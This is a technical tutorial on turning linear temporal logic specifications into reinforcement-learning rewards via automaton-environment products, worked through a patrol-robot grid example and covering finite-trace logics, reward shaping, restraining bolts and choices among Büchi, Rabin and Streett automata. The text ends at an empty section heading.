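# Compiling temporal logic specifications into rewards through automata products

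## What the translation starts from and what it produces

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time, for example that something must happen again and again, or that something else must never happen. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite history, but a learning algorithm needs a number at every step. Researchers therefore usually translate the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the history as it unfolds, then run it beside the environment and attach rewards to its moves. The alternative is to write the rewards by hand, but *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives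 the usual complaint that low-level rewards often fail to capture the high-level goal and that the goal is hard to work out from them.

### A patrol robot

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, credit the first attempt at deriving rewards from an automaton in this way to Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. Their first case study was a robot on a 5 × 5 grid that must visit region a infinitely often, visit region b infinitely often, and never enter region c. In LTL the task is

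GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c.

Their robot takes diagonal commands and follows them unreliably. The command "upper right" moves it right with probability 0.4, up with probability 0.4, and nowhere with probability 0.2. The example here uses a simpler robot that is easier to follow by hand. Its commands are north, south, east and west. Each moves it one cell with probability 0.8 and leaves it in place with probability 0.2, except that a command into the outer wall always leaves it in place. Cells are numbered by column and row from (0,0) at the bottom left. Cell (0,2) contains a, cell (4,2) contains b, and c fills the middle column except for a gap at (2,2). The robot (R) starts at (1,2).

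```
row 4   .  .  c  .  .
row 3   .  .  c  .  .
row 2   a  R  .  .  b
row 1   .  .  c  .  .
row 0   .  .  c  .  .
```

This is a labelled Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states (the 25 cells), a set A of actions, a start state s₀, and a function T, where T(s, x)(s′) is the probability that action x in state s leads to s′. It also has a set of atomic propositions (a, b and c) and a labelling function L, which maps each state to the set of propositions true there. So L(0,2) = {a}, and L(1,2) is the empty set.

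A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far, possibly at random. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state. Once the policy and the chance outcomes have settled the path, the robot's run s₀, s₁, s₂, … yields an infinite word L(s₀)L(s₁)L(s₂)…, whose letters are sets of propositions. LTL formulas are about such words. Write wⁱ for the word w with its first i letters removed. The definition then needs only a few clauses:

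- a proposition a holds of w when a belongs to the first letter of w;
- ¬φ and φ ∨ ψ have their ordinary logical meaning;
- X φ ("next") holds of w when φ holds of w¹;
- φ U ψ ("until") holds of w when ψ holds of wⁱ for some i ≥ 0 and φ holds of wʲ for every j < i.

The other two operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F ¬φ. The patrol formula nests them as GF a, which means that at every point on the run, the robot is at a or will visit it later, so it visits a infinitely often. The reverse order, FG a, requires the robot to eventually stay at a forever.

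A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that the run it produces satisfies the formula. Satisfying the formula with probability 1 is a weaker condition than satisfying it on every run. Sadigh and colleagues point out that their robot could fail to move at every step, so no policy satisfies the formula on all runs. But the chance of n failures in a row is 0.2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, and a policy with satisfaction probability 1 does exist.

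Most learning algorithms instead maximise the expected discounted return. If the rewards along a run are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Sadigh and colleagues used γ = 0.98, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 13 per cent as much as an immediate one. By contrast, the truth of GF a ∧ GF b does not depend on any finite stretch of the run, so deleting the first million steps would not change it. This mismatch causes most of the difficulty in translating formulas into rewards.

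### The automaton

A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a transition function that maps the current state and the next letter to a new state. Some transitions are marked as accepting. The automaton accepts an infinite word if its run takes accepting transitions infinitely often (the Büchi condition). The frequency doesn't matter, so a run that takes an accepting transition once every ten steps and one that does so once every ten thousand both satisfy the condition. The patrol task needs only three states, and since no cell has two labels, the whole automaton fits in a small table.

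| State | reads a | reads b | reads c | reads no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for a (start) | waiting for b | waiting for a | trap | waiting for a |
| waiting for b | waiting for b | waiting for a, **accepting** | trap | waiting for b |
| trap | trap | trap | trap | trap |

Between one accepting transition and the next, the word must contain an a and then a b, so infinitely many accepting transitions require infinitely many of both. Conversely, if a and b both occur infinitely often and c never occurs, the automaton never waits forever for either letter, so it takes infinitely many accepting transitions.

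Textbooks mostly put the marks on states. Casares (2025), in *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words*, traces the habit to automata over finite words, where accepting states are the natural choice, and argues against it for infinite ones. In the patrol task, marking the state "waiting for a" as accepting would make the automaton accept a robot that waits in an empty corner forever. Splitting that state into "has just seen b" and "is still waiting" fixes this but makes four states. Each extra state enlarges the next construction, which copies the whole grid once per automaton state. Casares also shows that marks can always be moved from states to transitions without adding states, by giving each transition the mark of the state it leaves.

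The patrol automaton is deterministic, meaning that each state and letter lead to exactly one next state. Some formulas, such as FG a, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. They need either a richer acceptance condition, such as Rabin's, or a nondeterministic automaton. In the nondeterministic case, the agent chooses between the possible next states through extra actions called ε-actions.

### The product

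The product MDP pairs each state s of the environment with each state q of the automaton. An action x leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability T(s, x)(s′) if q′ is the state the automaton enters from q on reading L(s), and with probability 0 otherwise. A transition in the product is accepting if the corresponding automaton transition is accepting. For the patrol robot, the product has 25 × 3 = 75 states, matching the sizes Hahn and colleagues list for their version of the Sadigh grid. Sadigh and colleagues used 150 states because the product with their Rabin automaton contained six copies of the grid.

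In this definition the automaton reads the label of the cell that the robot is leaving, so the automaton is one step behind the robot. Here is a run in which the robot's second command fails and all the others succeed.

| Step | Cell | Automaton state | Label read | Command | Next cell | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2) | waiting for a | none | west | (0,2) | waiting for a |
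| 2 | (0,2) | waiting for a | a | east (fails) | (0,2) | waiting for b |
| 3 | (0,2) | waiting for b | a | east | (1,2) | waiting for b |
| 4 | (1,2) | waiting for b | none | east | (2,2) | waiting for b |
| 5 | (2,2) | waiting for b | none | east | (3,2) | waiting for b |
| 6 | (3,2) | waiting for b | none | east | (4,2) | waiting for b |
| 7 | (4,2) | waiting for b | b | west | (3,2) | waiting for a (accepting) |
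| 8 | (3,2) | waiting for a | none | west | (2,2) | waiting for a |
| 9 | (2,2) | waiting for a | none | west | (1,2) | waiting for a |

At steps 5 and 9 the robot stands in the same cell and goes opposite ways. A deterministic policy on the grid alone cannot do that, because it has only one command for the gap at (2,2). If the command is east, the robot never gets back to a after crossing; if it is west, the robot never reaches b; north and south lead into c. Every such policy therefore has satisfaction probability 0. On the product the two situations are different states, so a memoryless policy can give them different commands. On the grid, that same policy has a finite memory, namely the automaton's state. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, uses a smaller example, a graph on which a player must alternate between two vertices, to show that a single bit of memory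 is enough for a task of this kind. The action of the policy that Sadigh and colleagues learned can also change with the automaton's state, for instance in cell (4,2) of their grid.

Randomness can replace memory here, which weakens the argument a little. If the robot chooses at random, in each cell, among the commands that do not lead into c, it will wander over all 21 safe cells forever and visit a and b infinitely often with probability 1, without remembering anything. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009) cites a general theorem to this effect for "upward-closed" conditions, meaning that seeing more things infinitely often never turns success into failure. For other tasks, randomness is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, in a model where it can either idle or drive there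 and back. A memoryless policy that drives there with any positive probability will almost surely do so again and again, and one that never drives there never visits. Both score 0, while a policy that remembers whether it has visited the station can score 1.

### End components

Whatever the policy, a run on the product almost surely settles in an end component, and all the later methods rely on this. An end component is a set of states, with a set of permitted actions for each, such that no permitted action can leave the set and the permitted actions make it possible to get from every state in the set to every other. Hahn and colleagues take this result from de Alfaro's 1998 doctoral thesis. They also take from it the result that, once inside an end component, a policy can stay there forever and, with probability 1, use every one of its state-action pairs infinitely often. To see why runs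 settle in end components, consider the states that a run visits infinitely often. If an action that the run repeats forever had some chance of leading to a state outside this set, the run would almost surely reach that state infinitely often, so the state would already be in the set.

Of the patrol product's 75 states, 42 pair a safe cell with one of the two waiting states. These form one large end component, provided that the robot avoids the commands that lead into c. Another 25 pair a cell with the trap and form a second end component, which has no accepting transition. The remaining 8 are the c cells where the automaton has not yet moved to the trap, and the robot only passes through them.

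With probability 1, a run satisfies the formula exactly when the end component it settles in contains an accepting transition. So the highest achievable satisfaction probability equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component and then taking accepting transitions infinitely often. Reaching the component does not guarantee success. The 42-state component contains smaller ones without accepting transitions, such as the single state in which the robot pushes against the outer wall at (0,0) while waiting for a, and a robot that settles there fails. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives this as the reason why rewarding the agent just for being inside an accepting component is not enough.

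The patrol robot starts inside its accepting component, so its highest probability of satisfying the specification is 1. This maximum can be lower in other problems. On the smaller of two "frozen" grids in Hahn and colleagues' tests, which has 16 states and a simple goal to reach, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.823.

### With the probabilities and without them

Rewards are unnecessary when the transition probabilities are known, because probabilistic model checking can compute the probability of satisfying the specification directly from the complete model. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes the standard procedure: build the product, find the maximal accepting end components by analysing its graph, and compute the highest probability of reaching any of them. The last step can be solved by linear programming or by value iteration, which repeatedly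 improves an estimate. Programs such as PRISM and Storm automate the whole procedure. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), it takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

A model-free learner, which never builds a model of the environment, cannot follow this procedure. It can run the automaton, because the automaton comes from the formula and the learner's software has all of it. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the automaton's state changes with the label at every move, without anyone having to write out the 75 states beforehand. But finding end components requires knowing which transitions are possible, and the paper assumes that the learner does not know even that.

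A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can misjudge whether the specification can be satisfied. Suppose that every attempt to leave the gap at (2,2) has a 1-in-10,000 chance of sliding into c. Patrolling means crossing the gap infinitely often, so the agent eventually slides with probability 1, no accepting end component remains, and the best satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0. Yet a learner that watches 1,000 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no slide. Model-based methods estimate the probabilities first and then run the classical procedure, but the learner has to store the estimates, and Bozkurt and colleagues note that this restricts such methods to small systems.

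### The order of work

What remains is to choose rewards on the product such that an agent maximising its return settles in an accepting end component without ever having to identify one. The work goes in this order:

1. The designer writes the task as a formula, in LTL if it goes on forever and in a finite-trace logic if it ends.
2. A translation program, such as Owl, turns the formula into an automaton of a suitable type.
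3. Software between environment and learner keeps track of the automaton's state and hands the learner the pair (s, q), which amounts to running the product.
4. The designer attaches rewards to the accepting condition. Sadigh and colleagues paid 500 in the states that should recur and −500 in those that should not.
5. The designer sets the discount factor, or several of them, and this choice depends on the rewards.
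6. The agent trains. For the patrol task Sadigh and colleagues ran 600 trials and reset the automaton every 200 steps, so that a robot that had once strayed into c could start again with a clean record.
7. Someone checks the learned policy against the formula itself, because a high return does not prove a high satisfaction probability. Hahn and colleagues did this with a model checker that had full access to the MDP.

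## Tasks that end: finite-trace formulas and episodic rewards

Reinforcement learning usually runs in episodes, and the environment returns to a start state after each one. The patrol task never ends on its own, but a delivery ends when the parcel arrives, and a game ends when someone wins. For tasks that end, the designer can interpret the formula over finite traces, where a trace is the sequence of labels that one episode produces. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) has the same operators as LTL, but the same formula can mean something quite different.

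The patrol formula GF a ∧ GF b changes meaning over finite traces. GF a still requires that at every step a holds now or later. Nothing follows the last step, so a must hold there, and that is enough to make GF a true. GF a therefore means only that the trace ends at a. Since no cell has both labels, no finite trace satisfies GF a ∧ GF b. FG a also means only that the trace ends at a, although over infinite words it is much stronger than GF a. A designer who trains the patrol robot in 200-step episodes still needs the infinite-trace meaning.

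### The last step

On finite traces, G ¬c reduces to ¬c at the last step, so a finished episode is enough to determine whether the robot avoided c throughout. Over infinite words, no finite prefix is enough to establish that the robot always avoids c.

The "next" formula X φ requires that a next step exists, so it is false at the last step whatever φ is. ¬X φ and X ¬φ are equivalent in LTL, but in LTLf they differ at the last step, where the first is true and the second is false. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds a "weak next", defined as ¬X ¬φ, which is always true at the last step. Suppose that every a must be followed at once by b, and that an episode obeys this rule until it ends on an a. Then G(a → X b) is false, but the version with weak next is true. The designer has to decide whether such an episode should satisfy the specification.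 The formula ¬X true holds only at the last step, so designers can use it to refer to the end of the trace inside a formula.

Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) adds regular expressions. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace starting now matches the expression ρ and φ holds where that stretch ends. Its counterpart [ρ]φ requires φ at the end of every matching stretch. F φ becomes ⟨true*⟩φ, and G φ becomes [true*]φ. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, give the example of a robot that needs permission before each entry into a restricted area:

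⟨((¬restricted)*; permission; (¬restricted)*; restricted)*; (¬restricted)*⟩ end

It reads like a small program: wait outside, get permission, wait, enter, repeat. They note that the LTLf equivalent is not obvious. Other properties, such as the trace having an even number of steps, cannot be expressed in LTLf. LDLf can express all regular languages, which are exactly the languages finite automata recognise, and translating it has no higher worst-case complexity than translating LTLf.

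### From formula to automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a trace letter by letter and accepts it if the run ends in an accepting state. Translation takes three steps:

1. An algorithm turns the formula into a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), whose states are sets of subformulas still to be satisfied. The NFA can be exponentially larger than the formula.
2. The subset construction turns the NFA into a DFA, whose states are sets of NFA states. This can add a second exponential, so the DFA can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.
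3. Minimisation merges the DFA states that no continuation can tell apart. It takes polynomial time in the size of the DFA and yields the unique smallest one.

Take a delivery task on the patrol grid. The robot must visit a, then visit b, and never enter c:

F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c.

A three-state NFA is enough. It waits for an a in state A and for a b in state B, and state D is accepting. On reading a in state A, it can move to B or stay, which amounts to guessing whether this a is the one that matters. On reading b in state B, it can move to D or stay. No state has a transition on c, so any c ends the run without acceptance. The subset construction tracks every state the NFA could be in. Of the eight possible subsets, a trace can reach only {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, D} and the empty set, so the DFA has four states.

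| DFA state | Still to be satisfied | reads a | reads b | reads c | reads no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, {A} | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c | has a | start | trap | start |
| has a, {A, B} | F b ∧ G ¬c | has a | done | trap | has a |
| done, {A, B, D}, **accepting** | G ¬c | done | done | trap | done |
| trap, ∅ | false | trap | trap | trap | trap |

The automaton is already minimal because no two of its states are equivalent. Only "done" is accepting, a single b leads to acceptance from "has a" but not from "start", and no input leads to acceptance from the trap. The table applies only when a and b are never true at the same step. If they could be, a single step with both would satisfy F(a ∧ F b), because F b includes the present step, and the automaton would need a transition from "start" to "done".

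The doubly exponential bound is usually not a serious problem in practice. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, say that typical objectives avoid deep nesting and that existing tools build their automata in milliseconds. Several of these tools translate the LTLf formula into a logic that the older program MONA accepts, and MONA then produces a minimal DFA. Lydia, which also handles LDLf, builds small automata for the subformulas and combines them from the bottom up. When the automaton is too big, formulas about the past are an alternative. Software can evaluate them from the current labels and the truth values of their subformulas one step earlier, and according to *preemptive restraining bolts* (2023), the state space then grows by a single exponential.

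### When to pay

If the robot receives a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters "done", it keeps that reward even if it then walks into c, which makes the formula false for the episode. The learner therefore has no reason to avoid c after the delivery.

Rewarding the first entry can also make the learner prefer the wrong delivery. Suppose two cells are labelled b. The robot can always reach the near one, but it lies on a slope, and with probability 0.9 the robot slides from it into c before the episode ends. The far cell is level, but the robot reaches it in time in only 95 per cent of episodes. The expected reward for first entry is 1 at the near cell and 0.95 at the far one, so the learner goes to the near cell. It then satisfies the formula with probability 0.1, compared with 0.95 if it went to the far cell.

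The most direct remedy is to give the reward at termination, 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state when the episode ends and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is 1 on successful episodes and 0 on the rest, its expected value equals the satisfaction probability, as Adalat and colleagues prove for their multi-agent setting. In their pursuit game, an intruder must breach a target area and nobody may ever collide. This game has the same trap as the delivery task, because a collision after the breach still makes the episode a failure.

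In the product defined earlier, the automaton reads the label of the cell the robot is leaving. This delay is harmless on an infinite run, but in an episode the automaton never reads the last label, so a robot that enters c on its final step would still be rewarded. Adalat and colleagues instead have the automaton read the start state's label first and then each later state's label as the agents arrive. They also include the elapsed time in the product state, because with a fixed time limit the best action can depend on how many steps remain.

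The learner also needs a signal that the episode is over. Brafman and colleagues add a "stop" action that makes a proposition "done" true and prevents any further action. They give rewards for formulas only at that point. They concede that the reward comes as a "surprise" when the agent chooses "stop", which makes learning slow. De Giacomo and colleagues instead assume that the environment supplies such a proposition, for example at the end of a game. If episodes vary in length, discounting adds a preference for finishing early.

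A second remedy is to end the episode on acceptance. The trace then stops at b, so no later event can violate the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues did this in their experiments, resetting the episode when the automaton reached an accepting state or a state from which success was impossible, or when the agent ran out of steps. But this changes the task, because G ¬c now covers only the time before delivery. The near cell on the slope therefore scores 1, and the agent learns nothing about what to do after delivery. With a formula such as G ¬c alone, the episode would end in success at its first safe step. Ending on acceptance is sound if the agent also stops there in deployment, or if the formula, once accepted, stays accepted whatever the agent does next.

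Rewarding differences in value between automaton states keeps the full task and gives the robot feedback earlier. Let V(q) be 1 for the accepting state and 0 for the others, and give a reward of V(q′) − V(q) whenever the automaton moves from q to q′. The robot gets +1 on entering "done" and −1 if it later enters c. The intermediate terms cancel over the episode, so the total is V of the last state minus V of the first, which here equals the reward given at termination.

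This simple version fails with discounting. At γ = 0.98, a robot that enters "done" at step 10 and c at step 60 keeps 0.98¹⁰ − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.52. A reward of γV(q′) − V(q) at each step restores the cancellation. The discounted sum over an episode of T steps is then γᵀV(q_T) − V(q₀), the same as a discounted reward at termination would give. The robot now loses 0.02 for every step it waits in "done", which is necessary for the sum to come out right.

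### Several formulas with separate rewards

Designers often have several formulas and want to reward each one. Brafman and colleagues attach a reward rᵢ to each formula φᵢ and give it at every step at which the trace so far satisfies φᵢ. This suits a standing duty, such as serving coffee whenever someone has asked for it. It rewards a single achievement far too often, since a robot that stays in a "done" state would receive the reward at every step. A designer who wants to reward only the first arrival at a goal g can write ¬g U (g ∧ last), where "last" is true only at the end of the trace so far. This formula is true at the first arrival and false at every later step.

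If the designer rewards only complete traces, the agent has to make as many formulas as possible true at the same time, because it gets no reward for those it satisfied earlier and then made false. The best behaviour can therefore differ between the two schemes even with the same formulas and rewards.

Brafman and colleagues compile each formula into its own minimal DFA and run the DFAs in parallel, so a product state is a tuple (q₁, …, qₘ, s). They prove that no two distinct states of the combined automaton are equivalent, so none can be merged. Two equivalent states would agree on which formulas are satisfied after every continuation, so their corresponding components would be equivalent in each DFA. Because each DFA is minimal, those components would have to be identical.

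In the delivery task, F(a ∧ F b) has a three-state DFA and G ¬c has a two-state one, so their product has six states. For the conjunction, three of the six merge into a single trap state, because the conjunction can no longer be satisfied once the robot has entered c. If the designer instead gives a reward of 5 for the delivery and 3 for avoiding c, the robot can still earn the 5 after entering c, so all six states are needed. Adding a formula later adds another component to the product and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

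The theorem does not rule out states that no trace can reach. These appear when the formulas overlap, and Brafman and colleagues suggest generating only the reachable states. The theorem also assumes that each formula's accepting states must stay distinguishable. De Giacomo and others later merged the separate automata into a single machine that outputs rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) say in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* that this can save exponentially many states.

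### Rules about things the agent cannot see

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, an authority other than the agent's designer writes the LTLf or LDLf formulas. The agent has its own sensors and reward, and the formulas describe what the authority's different sensors detect. The authority's software, named after the Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do, runs the automata and sends the agent only the current automaton states and an extra reward. De Giacomo and colleagues leave aside the question of how large that reward should be relative to the agent's own.

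One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. Without the bolt, it learns to bring one item to any person by the shortest path. The bolt adds the rules that everyone must get exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors must not get alcohol. Only the bolt can recognise people and remember who got what, but the automaton state it passes to the robot contains enough of this information for the robot to choose its next delivery.

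De Giacomo and colleagues offer a proof that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton states alone, but one step is doubtful. They argue that the next automaton state depends only on the current one and the bolt's new readings, and conclude that the transition probabilities don't depend on the bolt's current readings. That follows only if those readings have no further effect on what happens next once the agent's features and the automaton states are known. This assumption is questionable in their own Breakout test, where the agent sees the paddle and the ball but not the bricks, even though the ball bounces off them.

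The agents learned the tasks anyway, using a standard algorithm called n-step Sarsa:

- In Breakout, the bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move the paddle, and the other could also fire at the bricks. The same bolt worked for both. The agent that could fire trained for 5 minutes on 4 × 6 bricks, and the other for an hour on 4 × 5.
- In Sapientino, a children's game on a 5 × 7 grid with seven colours, a robot had to visit cells of each colour in a fixed order. A robot that could move in all directions learned to visit two cells of each colour in a 3-minute run. One that had to turn first was given an hour to learn all three.
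- In a simulated party with two guests, the robot found a policy that satisfied the rule after about a minute.

These results show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence of how fast or reliable it is. De Giacomo and colleagues set the time limits so that training always found a policy consistent with the formulas, though in general not an optimal one. They also sped up learning with reward shaping that they had no space to describe. They do not guarantee that the agent will obey the rules during or after training, since an authority can write a rule that the agent cannot follow.

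### Paying for progress

When the reward comes only at termination, the learner gets no signal until it first succeeds by chance. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, use the automaton to provide a signal earlier. They first turn the DFAs into a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads the agent's transitions and outputs rewards that depend on its own state. Specifications can be written in LTLf, LDLf, LTL about the past, regular expressions and parts of the programming language Golog, among others. All of these can be translated to DFAs, so one learning algorithm can serve them all. Their algorithm, QRM, keeps separate action values for each state of the machine. After every step in the environment, it computes the reward the machine would have given in each of its states and updates all the values at once.

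They also add potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ of the state, called the potential. The payment by differences above uses the same expression, but here it is added to the task's reward instead of replacing it. Camacho and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. They imagine an agent that can choose the labels, compute the best discounted reward v(q) it could get from each machine state q, and set Φ to −v(q).

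In their worked example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1. The potential is −0.9 at the start, −1 once the robot has the coffee, and 0 on success or after a violation.

| Move of the machine | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| stays at the start | 0 | 0.09 |
| start to "has coffee" | 0 | 0 |
| stays at "has coffee" | 0 | 0.1 |
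| start to violation | 0 | 0.9 |
| "has coffee" to violation | 0 | 1 |
| "has coffee" to success | 1 | 1 |

So the robot earns a positive reward for stepping on a decoration. This does no harm in the long run, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.9 on every run that ends in success or violation, and only success also brings the task reward. But if a time limit cuts the episode off after ten steps while the robot is carrying the coffee, the shaping rewards add up to only 0.9 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.55. A learner that treats the cut-off as a real ending would then get more reward by stepping on a decoration than by running out of time. Setting the potential to 0 at every ending removes the problem.

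Camacho and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning, QRM, and QRM with shaping in three environments, with 30 runs each. QRM beat Q-learning by a wide margin, and shaping improved results significantly further in the two grid worlds. Shaping made no difference in the third environment, where the agent moves through a continuous space and touches coloured balls. Only that environment used neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network or the task was responsible.

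The shaping rewards depend only on the machine's state, so the robot learns nothing from getting closer to the coffee. Adalat and Belardinelli try to fix this by replacing true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. A label such as "balanced" is 1 when a pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts. Negation turns a value v into 1 − v, "and" takes the minimum, F takes the maximum over time, and G takes the minimum over time. Their monitor stores the running values in registers and gives the formula's current value as the reward at every step. If the agent breaks a safety formula, the monitor fixes all later rewards at zero or a negative number. The monitor's size grows only linearly with the size of the formula.

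They compared this monitor in 12 environments with a Boolean monitor, which gives reward only in accepting states, and with each environment's handcrafted reward. The scores below are from six of the 12 environments and show the average percentage of task completion over all of training.

| Environment | Handcrafted reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07 | 4.84 | 94.77 |
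| Pendulum | 74.39 | 45.03 | 72.11 |
| Mountain Car | 39.82 | 37.04 | 42.28 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.45 | 43.44 | 45.61 |
| Island Navigation | 96.81 | 76.37 | 76.72 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86 | 62.16 | 58.96 |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12, though often by a point or two. The large gains were in control problems such as Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link arm and almost never receives a Boolean reward. The exception, Frozen Lake, contradicts Adalat and Belardinelli's claim that their monitor consistently matches or beats the Boolean one. They suggest that a distance measure can mislead in small grids because it ignores obstacles. The score may also favour their method. In Cartpole, for example, task completion is the average of the same two graded labels that the quantitative monitor rewards.

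Maximizing a graded reward also need not maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose one policy always brings b to degree 0.8 and no higher, while another brings it to 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it at 0. The first policy has the higher expected final value of F b, 0.8 against 0.7, but it never satisfies the formula in the Boolean sense. Adalat and Belardinelli also leave the register values out of the learner's state, which consists of the environment state and the monitor state. Because the reward depends on those values, two histories that end in the same learner state can lead to different rewards for the same action.

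## Tasks that never end: choosing an automaton

The patrol task has a deterministic Büchi automaton with three states, so its designer has nothing to choose. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG a, which requires the robot to eventually stay at a forever.

If a deterministic Büchi automaton recognized FG a, it would have to take an accepting transition after finitely many a's, because the word made only of a's satisfies FG a. After one letter without a and then more a's, it would have to take another accepting transition, because this word would also satisfy FG a if the a's continued forever. Inserting a letter without a after each new accepting transition produces a word with infinitely many letters without a. This word violates FG a, yet the automaton accepts it because it takes infinitely many accepting transitions. The argument depends on determinism, because with only one possible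 run, later letters cannot change the transitions already taken.

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognize FG a with three states. In the state "waiting", it can read any letter and stay. On reading a, it can also move to "committed", where every further a gives an accepting transition and any other letter leads to a trap. The automaton accepts a word if at least one run is accepting, so it is enough that some run moves to "committed" at the right time. In the product, the agent has to choose when to commit without seeing the rest of the word. It can do this for FG a because the robot can stay in cell (0,2) by pushing against the west wall forever, which ensures that a continues to hold. With some other automata, choosing correctly would require knowing future letters, which no agent can know.

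### Betting on a coin

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of an automaton that reads infinite sequences of a's and b's and must guess the next letter at each move. It could have one state that can read only a and another that can read only b, with every transition entering one of the two. A wrong guess ends the run, but the automaton accepts every sequence because some run always guesses right.

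If a fair coin produces the letters, every word it can produce is in the automaton's language, so the specification holds with probability 1. On the product, the probability of n correct guesses in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0.

The semantic satisfaction probability, PSem, is the highest probability with which any policy for the MDP produces a word in the automaton's language. The syntactic satisfaction probability, PSyn, is the highest probability with which any policy on the product takes accepting transitions infinitely often. In the coin example, PSem is 1 and PSyn is 0. In general, PSyn is at most PSem, because accepting runs occur only on words in the language. A policy that succeeds on the product therefore satisfies the specification, but the product can undervalue other policies that also satisfy it. A learner may then pass over a better policy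 for one that satisfies the formula only half the time but makes the letters predictable.

The gap can be smaller. *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe and Tang, 2023) describes an automaton over the letters 0, 1 and $ that accepts a word if it contains no $, or if it contains a 1 followed by nothing but $. When the automaton reads a 1, the agent has to decide whether only $'s will follow. On the paper's example process, PSem is 1/4 and PSyn is 1/8. Each word has at most one accepting run, but this doesn't help the agent, because finding that run still requires knowledge of the future.

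### Staying deterministic with Rabin automata

A designer can avoid guesses by keeping the automaton deterministic and using a richer acceptance condition. A deterministic Rabin automaton (DRA) has k pairs of sets of states. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) calls one set in each pair red and the other green. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits the red states only finitely often and the green states infinitely often. A DRA for FG a needs only two states, a green one that it enters whenever it reads a and a red one that it enters otherwise.

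Every LTL formula can be translated into a DRA, though the DRA can be very large. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) derives several translations from LTL to automata from a single logical theorem. The resulting DRAs can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the nondeterministic Büchi automata can be singly exponential. Both bounds are asymptotically optimal.

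A DRA helps the learner by adding no choices. Each word has one run, so PSyn equals PSem, and a deterministic memoryless policy on the product is enough to reach the maximum. The reward is harder to define, because red visits should carry no penalty if they eventually stop and the full penalty if they never do. Early attempts to assign rewards to the two colours directly could train the wrong policy. Parity automata, a relative of DRAs that numbers its states and accepts when the highest number seen infinitely often is even, can be turned into rewards, but Hahn and colleagues (2022) note that this has a drawback. Parity automata also often grow very fast in practice, according to *From linear temporal logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022).

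Streett conditions resemble Rabin conditions but are worse for a learner. A run satisfies a Streett condition if, for every pair, it visits red states finitely often or green states infinitely often, which is the natural way to write fairness requirements. GF a ∧ GF b needs only a one-state automaton with two pairs, in which every letter counts as red, letters with a are green for the first pair and letters with b are green for the second. The product is the bare grid, where no deterministic memoryless policy can patrol, so an algorithm that learns one best action per product state cannot represent a good policy. Converting a deterministic Streett automaton to a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can increase its size exponentially.

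Converting a DRA to a Büchi automaton increases its size only modestly. Hahn and colleagues put the resulting size at roughly the number of states times the number of pairs. The conversion keeps the original automaton as a waiting area and adds one copy of it for each pair, without that pair's red states and with its green states accepting. The agent jumps into a copy when it expects never to see the corresponding red states again. A 10-state DRA with 3 pairs gives at most 40 states plus a trap. The rewards become simpler, but the agent has to learn when to jump.

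### Limit-deterministic Büchi automata

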